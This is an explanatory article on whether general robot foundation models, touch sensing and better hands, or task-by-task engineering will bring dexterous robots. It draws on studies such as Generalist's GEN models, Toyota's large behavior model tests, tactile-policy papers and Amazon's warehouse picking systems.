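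The article describes an informal test in which Google's video generator Veo 3.1 was given one picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. In the video, the arm moved smoothly and did the steps in the right order. But the lever did not go all the way down, and the arm's simple gripper turned into a hand with four fingers.

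Predicting video seems to help a robot move its arm to the right place more than it helps with the final contact that tool use and assembly depend on. *Learning to Use Imagination* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a world-action model through 500 real trials on five tasks, such as putting objects away and handing over a plate, and compared it with a version in which the movement part of the model could not use the predicted video. More of that version's failures came while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it, while the full model's failures came more often during grasping and placing.

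The other experiment, *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), added prediction to a VLA in four ways and kept the rest of the model fixed. On simulated tasks that resembled the training data, the success rate rose from 96.7% to between 97.6% and 98.6%. With changes to conditions such as camera angle, lighting and layout, it rose from 71.8% to between 72.9% and 76.2%. The gains were larger on long tasks and with moving objects. The experiment shows that prediction is a useful addition to a VLA, but it did not test whether a video model is a better starting point, because all the models had a vision-language backbone.

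Generalist rejects both labels. It says it has spent over a year combining ideas from the two approaches, and that the choice between them matters less with enough physical data.

### General models against specialists

The most careful test of the claim that general models overtake specialists is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025). The team trained general models on about 1,700 hours of recordings, which covered more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and included public data. On tasks that were part of this training, it compared three policies: a specialist trained only on that task, the general model without fine-tuning, and the general model fine-tuned on the specialist's recordings. On new tasks, it compared only the specialist and the fine-tuned model, because it did not expect the general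 model to succeed without fine-tuning.

The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. It also ran 200 simulated trials for most combinations. The people judging the real trials did not know which policy was running. The team ran the policies in random order and, before each run, arranged the objects to match a picture laid over the live camera view, so that every policy started from the same scene.

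On tasks in its training data, the general model without fine-tuning did about as well in simulation as the specialists, and worse than them in ordinary tests on real robots. After fine-tuning, it beat them on average in every setting. In simulation, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on only 3 of 16 tasks when conditions matched the training data, but on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions. Much of the benefit of broad training was therefore that the robot coped better with changed conditions.

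The general training also reduced the number of recordings needed for new tasks. The team tested five long real-world tasks that were not in that training, including fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle and setting a breakfast table. The fine-tuned model got further than the specialist on four of them. When setting the breakfast table, it beat the specialist with 15% of that task's recordings. Across five simulated tasks, it needed less than 30% of the data to match the specialist.

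These results call for caution because few runs of the hardest tasks succeeded completely, so the team mainly compared how many steps each policy finished. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only a third of the time, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. The team also found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have held back the general model. The specialists were neural networks trained from scratch, so the experiment doesn't compare general models with the programmed machines that factories already use, which is the comparison a factory owner would make.

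The Toyota researchers also varied the amount of broad training. When only 15% of a new task's recordings were available, each increase in broad training improved the share of steps that the simulated robot completed. They concluded that less broad training might be enough when recordings of the task are plentiful. This supports a weaker version of the view, in which broad training reduces the recordings needed for each new skill but the robot still has to be trained on that skill.

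### Generalist's results from GEN-0 to GEN-1.5

Generalist has made the strongest claims about scale, using far more data than Toyota. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model improves with more data. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks and measured the prediction error, which is how far the model's next movement lies from the one in a recording that it did not train on. The error followed

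*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

where *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in the broad training, and *D*c and α are constants that the researchers fit to each set of tasks. The size of α matters a great deal. Halving the error takes four times as much data if α is 0.5, and about a thousand times as much if α is 0.1. An improvement can be entirely predictable and still unaffordable.

Two other findings complicate the formula. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 7 billion kept improving, so more data helps only if the model is large enough. Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than its volume, but the formula gives every sequence equal weight.

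In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which the company had pretrained on recordings of people wearing sensors, without any robot data. For each new task, it then used about an hour of robot recordings. Generalist gives these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

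The company's headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match the averages for these three tasks, and it admits that other tasks did not reach 99%. The first two columns test the view more cleanly, because they compare GEN-0 with a version that had no pretraining. Generalist used more data and computing power for GEN-1 than for GEN-0, but it also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 64% to 99% came from scale.

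Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes the closest parallel to language models. GPT-3 became known for learning a new task from an example or two in its prompt. Generalist put one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into GEN-1.5's 30-second memory, without any further training. The robot then succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and working zips. After ten small updates to the model, using five minutes of recordings per task, the average rose to 83%.

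Generalist says that it did not design the model or its training to produce this ability. If so, the ability is good evidence for the core of the view, that broad physical training can yield general skills. However, the tasks are simple and brief, and Generalist acknowledges that skills learned from a single demonstration break down more easily than fine-tuned ones. All the GEN figures also come from Generalist, which sells the models.

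### What a falling prediction error shows

Generalist reports that GEN-1.5's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining, which shows that the model was still learning from its data. This is weaker evidence about the effect of data alone than the GEN-0 curve, because Generalist changed the model's architecture and algorithms during that time.

A low error also doesn't show that a robot will succeed at a task. The error is an average over whole recordings, and most of a recording is easy movement through open air. A policy can match 95 of 100 movements almost exactly but miss by a few millimetres in the five that push a plug into its socket. Its average error will be low, but the insertion will fail. Physical Intelligence's robot had this kind of problem with its screwdriver before the extra practice.

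Researchers measure a model's prediction error on recordings of a person doing the task properly, so the model's output doesn't affect the next image. When the model controls a robot, each small error changes what the cameras show next, and errors can add up until the robot is in a position that no recording contains.

Prediction error is also large when a model chooses a different movement that would work, such as passing a cup on the right when the person passed it on the left. Generalist therefore uses a second measure, which is low when the model's movements stay close to ones that people made, even if the model leaves out some of the possibilities. Some models did well on this measure and badly on prediction error, and Generalist found that these could be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

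Success on real robots is more direct evidence. Generalist fine-tuned several versions of GEN-0 on the same 5.6 hours of recordings, and in blind comparisons those with more pretraining succeeded more often on average. So prediction error and success improve together, but the company has not published a rule for converting one into the other. It uses its formula to forecast the prediction error in handling clothes after a billion recorded sequences, but that forecast doesn't include how often a robot would succeed. GEN-0's best success rates, up to 99% in some cases, also needed more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

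The amount of task-specific data a robot needs is probably a better measure of progress towards a general model. Generalist aims to keep reducing the robot data needed for a new task while raising the success rate. GEN-1 reached 99% success on its three tasks with about an hour of data for each, and GEN-1.5 reached 83% on ten different tasks with five minutes for each. Customers still have to supply data of their own. When Physical Intelligence opened a waiting list for online access to its models in October 2026, it asked applicants how many hours of teleoperated recordings they had already collected. In the same week another start-up, Dream Labs, offered a model that needs no fine-tuning, but only for fixed robots with two arms.

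## The view that dexterity needs touch and better hands

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that companies training humanoids are collecting the wrong data. He made the case in an essay on his blog on 26 September 2025, according to Edwards (2025), in *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*. The argument that Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, sets out has three premises and a conclusion:

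- **Human dexterity depends on touch.** People rely on rich signals from their skin and muscles whenever they handle things.
- **Learning needs the right signals.** Training on large amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already found ways to capture what matters in them. Nobody has done this for touch.
- **Companies leave touch out.** They train humanoids mainly on videos of people's hands and recordings of movement.
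- **Conclusion:** these robots won't become dexterous, however much of this data they get.

Humanoid companies say their robots will do manual jobs as people do them now, without anyone rearranging the work. Brooks judges them by that claim, so a robot that can do some household tasks would not prove him wrong. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

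### Lighting a match with numb fingers

Brooks's most vivid evidence is two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, although she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to take a match from the box, then fails to pick one up from the table. She goes back to the box, straightens the matches, gets one out, fumbles it into position and lights it. This takes about four times as long as before.

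The videos show only one person, but a controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) had 11 people pick up metal pegs, one at a time, and put them into holes half a millimetre wider than the pegs. A hand surgeon then numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of one hand. Six of them also did the task after a salt-water injection, which did not have the same effect, so the injection itself was not the cause.

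Everyone could still do the task with numb fingers, but they took much longer and pressed with different forces. In the five people who had their weaker hand numbed, the eyes normally moved about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand when they placed pegs. After the injection, this lead shrank to 73 milliseconds because people watched the peg in their fingers instead of looking ahead to the hole, using vision to make up for part of the lost touch.

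*Paradoxical effect of digital anaesthesia on force and corticospinal excitability* (Duque, Vandermeeren and colleagues, 2005) found that numbing the thumb and index finger reduced people's maximum pinch force by 29%. *The effects of digital anaesthesia on predictive grip force* (2001) found that people with numb fingers grip harder than necessary but can still time their grip to an object's movement. People predict much of what will happen when they move something, and use touch mainly to judge how hard to grip and to check whether the prediction was right.

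These people had learned to use their hands with touch and then suddenly lost it, so the results don't show what someone could learn without it. One reader of Brooks's essay brought up Kim, a woman born without a sense of touch. Neuroscience News' *How the Human Brain May Tap Into Visual Cues* reports that she also lacks proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and relies on vision, hearing and balance. Brooks replied that she has built a remarkably independent life, but that her hands can't do what factory work or nursing requires. He said that nobody without touch can, for example, reach into the inner pocket of a bag, recognise the objects there and pull out the right one.

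The pocket example supports Brooks's view better than the match example, because people who can't see what they are handling have nothing to replace touch with. When people can see what they are doing, numbness mostly makes them slower and clumsier. Brooks told another reader that his argument was about whether robots can learn the tasks at all, not about speed, but the woman with the match and the people with the pegs still finished their tasks.

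### Speech, images and text as precedents

Supporters of general models see speech, images and text as evidence that large amounts of data are enough, but Brooks says that engineers did essential work before the learning started. Speech-recognition software usually cuts a recording into overlapping pieces of about 25 milliseconds and splits each piece into bands of frequencies. This builds on the work of telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of the sound a listener needs to understand the words. Image-labelling networks process neighbouring parts of a picture together and look for the same patterns everywhere in it, a design inspired by research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models work with text that software has already split into tokens.

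People can also record speech, pictures and text and send them elsewhere to play back or read later, but they have no equivalent for touch. Brooks concludes that it is an expensive mistake to train robots for dexterity without knowing what touch consists of or being able to measure it.

Language models fit this argument least well. Brooks himself notes that they became fluent without any experience of the things that words refer to, which surprised almost everyone. A reader of the essay asked whether robots might become dexterous in the same way, given enough video. The analogy is weak in that a language model learns to produce text from complete examples of text, while a robot has to produce movements with the right force, which video doesn't record. Two people holding a glass can look the same on video even if one is squeezing it three times as hard.

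Brooks was largely right about what companies were doing in 2025. Figure had just announced that it would teach its robots from first-person video of people. Tesla was moving away from teleoperation and recording workers who wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras as they folded T-shirts and picked things up. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review from October, still describes robots that learn by imitation as relying mostly on vision, but calls adding touch an active area of research.

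Researchers have also started to record touch. Brooks describes a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT with a robot hand fixed to it about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records its touch sensor readings, while the wearer feels the forces on its joints. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), researchers trained a robot on a fixed number of robot recordings and added recordings of people that included touch. Without the human recordings, the robot never succeeded at turning a page, screwing in a light bulb or flipping a switch. With 500 human recordings, it succeeded in 29% of attempts on average, and with 1,000, in 84%. This supports Brooks's claim that the type of data matters. It also suggests that the general-model companies are right about the benefits of scale, provided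 that their data includes touch.

### How robot touch sensors work

A touch sensor can measure things that are hard for a robot to see, such as how hard it is gripping, what a surface feels like and whether an object is slipping. One of two common designs is the pressure array, a thin sheet divided into a grid of cells. Pressing a cell changes an electrical property, such as its resistance, and software turns the readings into a coarse picture of where the object is pushing and how hard. Arrays can be cheap, but a simple one measures only pressure straight into the finger, which is why Li and colleagues' rubber domes helped their robot with light bulbs.

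A camera-based touch sensor has a soft pad on the outside of the fingertip and a small camera behind it. The camera records how the pad changes shape when an object presses into it. If the object drags the surface sideways, points on the pad move across the picture, so the software can estimate sideways force and slip. *VTAM* (2026) uses this movement in place of a separate force sensor. Some pads are see-through, so the camera can also see the object before contact. *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026), a review of these sensors, covers uses such as predicting whether a grasp will hold, turning an object in the hand and inserting parts.

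Both designs fall well short of human skin. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. The four types respond to different combinations of steady pressure, change and area. A camera-based pad can show the shape of an object in great detail, but it covers only a small part of the hand, and the space its camera needs makes the finger thicker. It can also be slow. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) recorded touch images 20 times a second, while some human receptors respond to vibrations of up to about 400 cycles a second. Images at that rate miss the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

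Touch sensors also wear out, because their soft surface rubs against everything the robot handles. A scratched or replaced pad can give different readings from the one the policy trained with. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) looks for ways to do without touch sensors once a robot is at work, because they add hardware and maintenance.

### The same robot with and without touch

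The most direct test of Brooks's view is to train a robot with and without touch and compare the results. Xing and colleagues did this with industrial connectors and found that force and fingertip sensing brought a large gain. Several papers from 2026 make more comparisons. *τ* and *ForeTac-VLA* add touch to a vision-language-action model, *TacPAC* adds it to a world-action model, and *ViHaTeleop* uses a robot hand with sensors in several fingertips.

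| Study | Tasks | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ* | Four tasks that depend on contact | 29% | 71% |
| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* | Five tasks, including turning a page and screwing in a light bulb | 26% | 70% |
| *TacPAC* | Five tasks that depend on contact | 22% | 64% |
| *ForeTac-VLA* | Four tasks that depend on contact | 59% | 69% to 95%, depending on the design |
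| *ViHaTeleop* | Putting a peg in a hole, stacking cubes, moving fruit | 16% | 24% |

Touch helped on average in every study, but the table probably overstates how much. Most of these comparisons come from researchers presenting a new way to use touch, who chose tasks where they expected it to matter. The version without touch is often a weak baseline, because it is a model designed around touch with a part removed. In *TacPAC*, the model reached 64% with touch and 22% without it, a gain of 42 percentage points. But π0.5, Physical Intelligence's camera-only model, reached 36% on the same tasks, which reduces the gain to 28 points. π0.5 also beat VITaL, a policy with touch sensors that reached only 22%.

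The results also depend on how a model uses the readings. In *ForeTac-VLA*, adding touch readings to the model's other inputs raised success from 59% to 69%. Each version made 80 attempts, so the difference is eight successes and could be chance. Success rose to 80% with a step that relates touch to the images and the instruction, and eventually to 95% when information could flow in both directions. The sensors stayed the same, so much of the gain came from the design of the network.

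Touch makes little difference to picking things up. When *τ* removed touch from its model, the robot still grasped and picked up the objects in every attempt, but it failed in the precise steps that followed. *ViHaTeleop* also found that touch helped most when contact was critical and did little for tasks that depend mainly on vision.

A robot can also have touch sensors and barely use them. *TacInno* (2026) tested this in five models by replacing their touch readings with a fixed picture that showed no contact. Each model tried to lift a can and a bottle from the same 100 starting set-ups, with and without real touch readings. FTP-1, which had trained on a large amount of touch data, lifted the can 94 times with touch and 80 times without it. It lifted the bottle 61 times with touch and 77 times without. *TacInno*'s own model fell from 88 to 0 with the can and from 78 to 8 with the bottle.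 These results show that the new model depends on touch, but not that lifting a can requires it, because FTP-1 usually succeeded without it. A model that depends so heavily on touch would also be of little use if a sensor broke.

*VT-WAM* (2026) found a similar problem in a robot wiping a vase. The model kept relying on images, even when the eraser had lost contact with the surface, unless it was guided to attend more to touch during contact. With that guidance, it used touch readings to find the surface again.

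Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most policies turn the latest sensor readings directly into movements, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. One way to build this into a robot is to have its model predict what it will feel next, as a person does when reaching for a hammer. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling*, removing the prediction but keeping the touch readings lowered the robot's success rate from 70% to 42%. In *ForeTac-VLA*, prediction on its own added only about one percentage point.

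The studies are hard to combine because they use different sensors, networks and tasks, as *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) points out. Changing a sensor also changes the fingertip, and a soft pad may grip better than a hard one even if the policy doesn't use its signals. To separate these effects, *TacO* (2026), a benchmark for touch sensors, gives two policies the same data from the same fingertip but removes the touch readings for one of them.

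### What cameras can tell a robot about contact

The main reply to Brooks is that cameras can often show contact indirectly. A plug that catches on the rim of a socket tilts in the gripper or stops moving, and a sponge flattens against a pan. A camera on the robot's wrist can see these changes from a few centimetres away. The arm's joints also give a clue, because if the robot tries to move forward a centimetre and gets only half as far, something is probably in the way.

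Robots have already done a good deal without touch sensing, including Physical Intelligence's Ethernet insertions and its Robot Olympics tasks. Those tasks came from a contest set by Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Brooks's company, Robust.AI. Brooks had cited the contest as a list of things humanoids couldn't do, and relied on Holson's view that the lack of touch and force feedback held learned robots back. Holson has since changed his mind about several of the tasks, but the robot failed too often to show that cameras are enough to do them reliably.

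*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared touch sensors with wrist cameras by training policies for one robot arm on six tasks, including fine alignment, finding hidden objects and maintaining steady contact. Among policies without touch sensors, those with wrist cameras did much better than those without, which supports the idea that a close view reveals something about contact. But on tasks that depended on contact, policies with touch sensors but no wrist cameras did better than policies with wrist cameras but no touch sensors.

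*Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies* describes a "teacher" policy trained with both cameras and touch, and a "student" policy with only cameras that was trained to copy how the teacher turns noise into movements. On four real tasks, the student's success rate was 22.5 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary camera-only policy and only 3.75 points below the teacher's. The images must have contained most of the information the robot needed for these tasks, but the robot needed touch during training to learn how to use that information.

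If that result holds for more tasks, Brooks is right that touch should be in the training data but wrong to think that every working robot needs it in its fingers. Touch in the training data alone wouldn't help inside the pocket of a bag or behind a computer, where the cameras see nothing. Brooks has also narrowed his claim. He told a reader that he has nothing against other sensors, and that he objects to the plan, which he attributes to Tesla and Figure, to rely on ordinary cameras alone.

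### Grippers and hands with fingers

Most robots still use a gripper with two parallel fingers that open and close. Engineers developed this design in the mid-1960s, and the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions of it. Warehouses also use suction cups, which work so well on soft parcels that packaging and suction cups have developed together, according to Brooks. These tools are strong, simple and durable. But a two-fingered gripper can't roll a screw between its fingertips or shift its hold on a pen, so the robot has to turn its whole wrist, use its other arm or put the object down and pick it up again. The gripper's size can also be a problem, as the shirt sleeve in the Robot Olympics showed.

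A hand like a person's could do more, but it is very hard to build. Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers robust, strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Laboratories have built many such hands over the past few decades, and he says that none has led to a design in practical use. He argues that when a video shows a hand doing one task well, the skill doesn't extend far beyond that task.

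Robot hands are hard to build partly because they have little room for motors. A human hand has more than 20 degrees of freedom, and a robot hand needs a way to drive each joint that it copies. Motors that fit inside the fingers or palm are small and weak. They also get hot during a tight grip, because an electric motor needs current to maintain a force even when it isn't moving. Designers can put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, as tendons do, but the cables stretch and wear. Gears make a small motor stronger, but they add friction, which makes it harder to sense light contact through the joints. Every extra joint also adds cost and another part that can break.

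More joints also make it harder to collect training data. Holson notes that teleoperators struggle to do more with a robot's fingers than open and close them. Better hands may therefore help little until operators have a better way to control them while recording, such as the glove from MIT.

Figure is trying to improve the hands, the sensors and the model together. It says the fingertip sensors that work with its Helix 02 model can detect a force of three grams, enough to feel a paperclip. Cameras in the palms show the robot what it is holding when its fingers or other objects block the view from its head. The palm camera helps with the pill task because the pill is often hidden from the head camera, and touch helps with the syringe task because the plunger's resistance varies. According to Figure, these sensors also let the robot unscrew a bottle cap without crushing the bottle, and take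 small metal parts from an untidy pile in the company's own factory, using touch to check its grip.

Figure says the robot did all four tasks autonomously, but gives no success rates. It also didn't test the robot with the touch sensors or palm cameras switched off, so it is impossible to tell which of them accounted for the results. Figure's decision to add touch supports Brooks's argument, because he had named the company as one that expected video to be enough. But it weakens his prediction, which assumed that humanoid makers would go on training without touch.

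## The view that robots will spread one task at a time

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots will spread one paid job at a time. His case begins with a concession. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, accepts that large models trained on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He doubts that the public or investors will wait that long, and he proposes a quicker way to get useful robots and the missing data:

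- General models need recordings of varied physical work, and by his estimate the field is about 100,000 years of recordings short.
- Robots at work could make such recordings around the clock. But most industrial robots repeat the same motions, and the general-purpose robots that would do varied work don't exist yet.
- A company can start with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, such as sorting parcels.
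- To make the robot reliable enough that customers will pay for it, the company should combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering".
- The working robots then collect data, which improves them and helps them learn neighbouring jobs. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel.

He uses "old-fashioned engineering" to mean step-by-step methods based on geometry and physics, such as calculating which joint angles will bring a gripper to a given point, or planning a path that avoids collisions. Engineers divide the problem into modules, and can test, repair or replace each one separately. In an end-to-end model, a single network turns camera images into movements, so if the robot drops a box, it is much harder to find which part of the network caused the error.

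Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort parcels in postal and warehouse facilities. They work autonomously but drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of robot data, or about seven seconds per parcel. Ambi has since moved on to stacking parcels, which Goldberg describes as a very different job.

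Ambi's record supports the first half of his argument better than the second. It shows that a robot can earn money while collecting data, but the 22 years of data come from one task, sorting parcels. Stacking still involves parcels, so it is a much smaller step from sorting than using a screwdriver would be.

Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that humanoids would not become surgeons or butlers within ten years. As evidence, he said no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. Within about a year, a laboratory robot was fitting twist-lock bulbs, so at least one of his examples is out of date.

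### How a modular system picks a parcel

The best-documented modular system is Robin, an Amazon robot arm that takes parcels from a pile on a conveyor belt and puts them one at a time on small mobile robots. The tool at the end of its arm has one or more suction cups. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, describe how it works:

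1. **Find the parcels.** A camera above the belt takes colour and depth images. A neural network outlines each parcel and labels its material, for example a rigid box or a soft bag.
2. **Propose picks.** The software lists many possible picks. Each consists of a point on a parcel, an angle for the tool and a choice of suction cups to switch on.
3. **Describe each pick in numbers.** These include the parcel's height, how flat its surface is, how squarely the cups would meet it and how it lies among its neighbours.
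4. **Estimate success.** A model made of decision trees, trained on about 395,000 earlier picks, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the robot will keep hold of the parcel.
5. **Rank and check.** Starting with the most promising pick, the software checks whether the arm can reach it without hitting anything, and chooses the first one that passes. These checks are slow, so ranking the picks first saves time.
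6. **Pick, scan and place.** The robot carries out the pick, scans the parcel and puts it on a mobile robot. Then it starts again with a new picture. Engineers can use the recorded outcome to retrain the model in step 4.

*Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), a second paper from the same team, reports that the Robin robots were handling up to 6 million parcels a day and had handled more than 2 billion in total.

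Amazon has since tested replacements for single modules, as Goldberg recommends. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), Wang, van Baar and colleagues tried to beat a decision-tree model that used features chosen by experts. Neural networks pretrained on general images did clearly worse than the decision trees. A network did better than the decision trees after the researchers pretrained it on 343,000 images from Amazon's own robots and then trained it on the outcomes of 275,000 picks that an engineered system had made.

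This is a small version of Goldberg's flywheel, since an engineered robot did paid work and the data from that work trained a better module. But 1% of the warehouse images produced most of the gain, so more data of the same kind may soon add little.

Another improvement adjusts the proposed picks. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shift and turn the tool slightly from each proposed position towards one with a higher estimated chance of success. They needed only 1,000 real picks, from which they made about 28,000 examples by adding random changes to each pick and using the existing success model to judge which version was better.

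They compared the robots with and without this step on a million picks each, in test cells that resemble Robin's. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. At 6 million parcels a day, the same improvement would prevent about 26,000 misses daily. When a pick misses, the parcel often stays on the belt and the robot can try again, but if it falls outside, a person has to clear it away. The share of picks that lifted two or more parcels at once rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%.

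### Putting items on crowded shelves

Epoch AI gave warehouse picking its highest rating partly because of Vulcan, an Amazon robot that takes items out of storage shelves and puts others in. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's robotic system for putting items in, a job people do more than 14 billion times a year. The shelves are fabric bookcases that mobile robots carry around the warehouse. The compartments are often crowded, and elastic bands across the front stop items from falling out.

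The engineers built a separate device for each part of the job. One turns the item to the best angle, another pulls the elastic bands aside, and a robot arm inserts the item. The arm's gripper has two paddles with small conveyor belts that feed the item into the compartment. A thin metal plank slides out of the gripper and pushes the items already there to one side, while the robot measures how much room it has made.

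The system chooses its next move with an explicit formula. Suppose it has stowed *N* items in *T* seconds. For each possible move it estimates the probability *p* of success, the time *t*₁ the move takes if it succeeds and the time *t*₀ if it fails. The stowing rate it can expect after the move is

*p* × (*N* + 1) / (*T* + *t*₁) + (1 − *p*) × *N* / (*T* + *t*₀)

For example, a robot that has stowed 10 items in 150 seconds is stowing 240 items an hour. Putting an item into a free space succeeds about 91% of the time and takes 11 seconds, or 18 if the robot gives up. The formula gives an expected rate of 243 items an hour. Sweeping other items aside to make room succeeds 67% of the time and takes 14 seconds, or 20 if it fails, which gives 232. The robot should therefore use the free spaces first.

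Amazon's stowing robot initially chose each move using fixed rules and the average success rate for that type of move. Replacing these with models trained on the robot's own record raised the stowing rate by about 7%.

The engineers also found two limits in the data from paid work. They have to collect new data whenever they change the robot's behaviour. Most of the data also came from similar situations, because the rules favoured fitting the largest item into the smallest space that would hold it. To learn about other situations, the engineers had to make the robot deliberately try riskier moves in up to 5% of cases.

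In 100,000 attempts, the robots stowed 86% of items properly. In 9% of attempts, the item didn't go in, but the robot kept hold of it and could try again later. The other 5% ended in a fault, usually something falling on the floor, and 244 attempts damaged an item. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

At that speed, each robot would drop about ten items an hour. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, which is hard to reconcile with this drop rate. They may have been thinking of easier jobs, and Amazon may have improved the robot since.

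The system still needs one worker to check the incoming items and feed three robots, and Epoch AI notes that Vulcan calls for help with items it can't handle. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, workers would no longer need stepladders and would stow 4.5% faster.

### Containers, car plants and homes

Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers in warehouses, including Gap's. It unloads autonomously, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Epoch AI estimates that it costs $300,000 to $500,000. Like Vulcan, it does one kind of work and doesn't look like a person.

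Humanoids have much less of a work record. According to The Robot Report, Figure had deployed its Figure 02 robot by September 2025 at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reported in mid-2026 that Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. These deployments show that manufacturers are willing to try humanoids, but they don't show how often a person has to step in.

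The largest plan is an agreement between the logistics company GXO and Apptronik, which makes the humanoid Apollo. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), they have worked together since 2024 and will expand trials in working warehouses from 2027, with Apollo picking, packing, sorting and moving containers. If the robots meet productivity and safety targets, GXO will start using them in North America in late 2027 and may have up to 1,000 worldwide within four years. The number depends on trials that haven't happened yet, which will also be needed to find out how much of the work Apollo can do without an operator.

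Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that it planned to use that company's Atlas humanoid in its car plants, starting with sorting parts in 2028. Tesla is developing its own humanoid, Optimus, but Elon Musk told investors that month that Tesla was not yet using it in its factories to any significant extent.

Makers of specialised robots argue that humanoids will always be harder to make reliable. David Brandt, technology chief of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms, points out in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a system's reliability is the product of the reliability of its parts. If each joint works on 99.9% of days, an arm with six joints would be out of order about one day in 170, and a humanoid with 50 joints about one day in 20. Humanoid makers can narrow the gap by using better parts or by designing the robot to keep working when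 one joint fails.

Single-task robots have already spread widely in homes. Epoch AI puts the combined market for cleaning robots and lawn mowers at $10 billion. 1X's NEO is an attempt to go beyond single tasks, and its remote-control sessions are also meant to teach the robot new ones. This resembles Goldberg's flywheel, but Ambi's machines need a person a few times an hour, while NEO needs one for the whole of a difficult chore, so the cost of labour grows with every NEO sold.

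Homes are also where spreading task by task works least well. A warehouse can stay the same for years, but people buy new pans and move their furniture. Epoch AI argues that they won't want to retrain a robot each time.

### The companies that both sides claim

On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence announced the Pi API, the online service for which it had opened a waiting list. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers upload recordings, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and then run their robots over an internet connection. The company's partners include Weave, which works on folding laundry, and Ultra, which works on packing orders. Actor uses a Physical Intelligence model in an unmanned wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah. The start-up Almond spent four days improving a model that its own robots use to smooth the edges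 of parts.

Supporters of general models can cite these companies as evidence for their own view, because models from one developer are used for laundry, packing and heavy machinery. Physical Intelligence argues that if developers had to solve the problem of physical skill from scratch for every application, "the challenges become insurmountable".

People who expect robots to spread one task at a time can cite the same companies as evidence. Each company took on a particular job, recorded demonstrations, trained a model, tested it and used the failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need an entire company. It also expects to improve its models by learning from how customers use them, which is Goldberg's flywheel with a general model replacing most of the modules.

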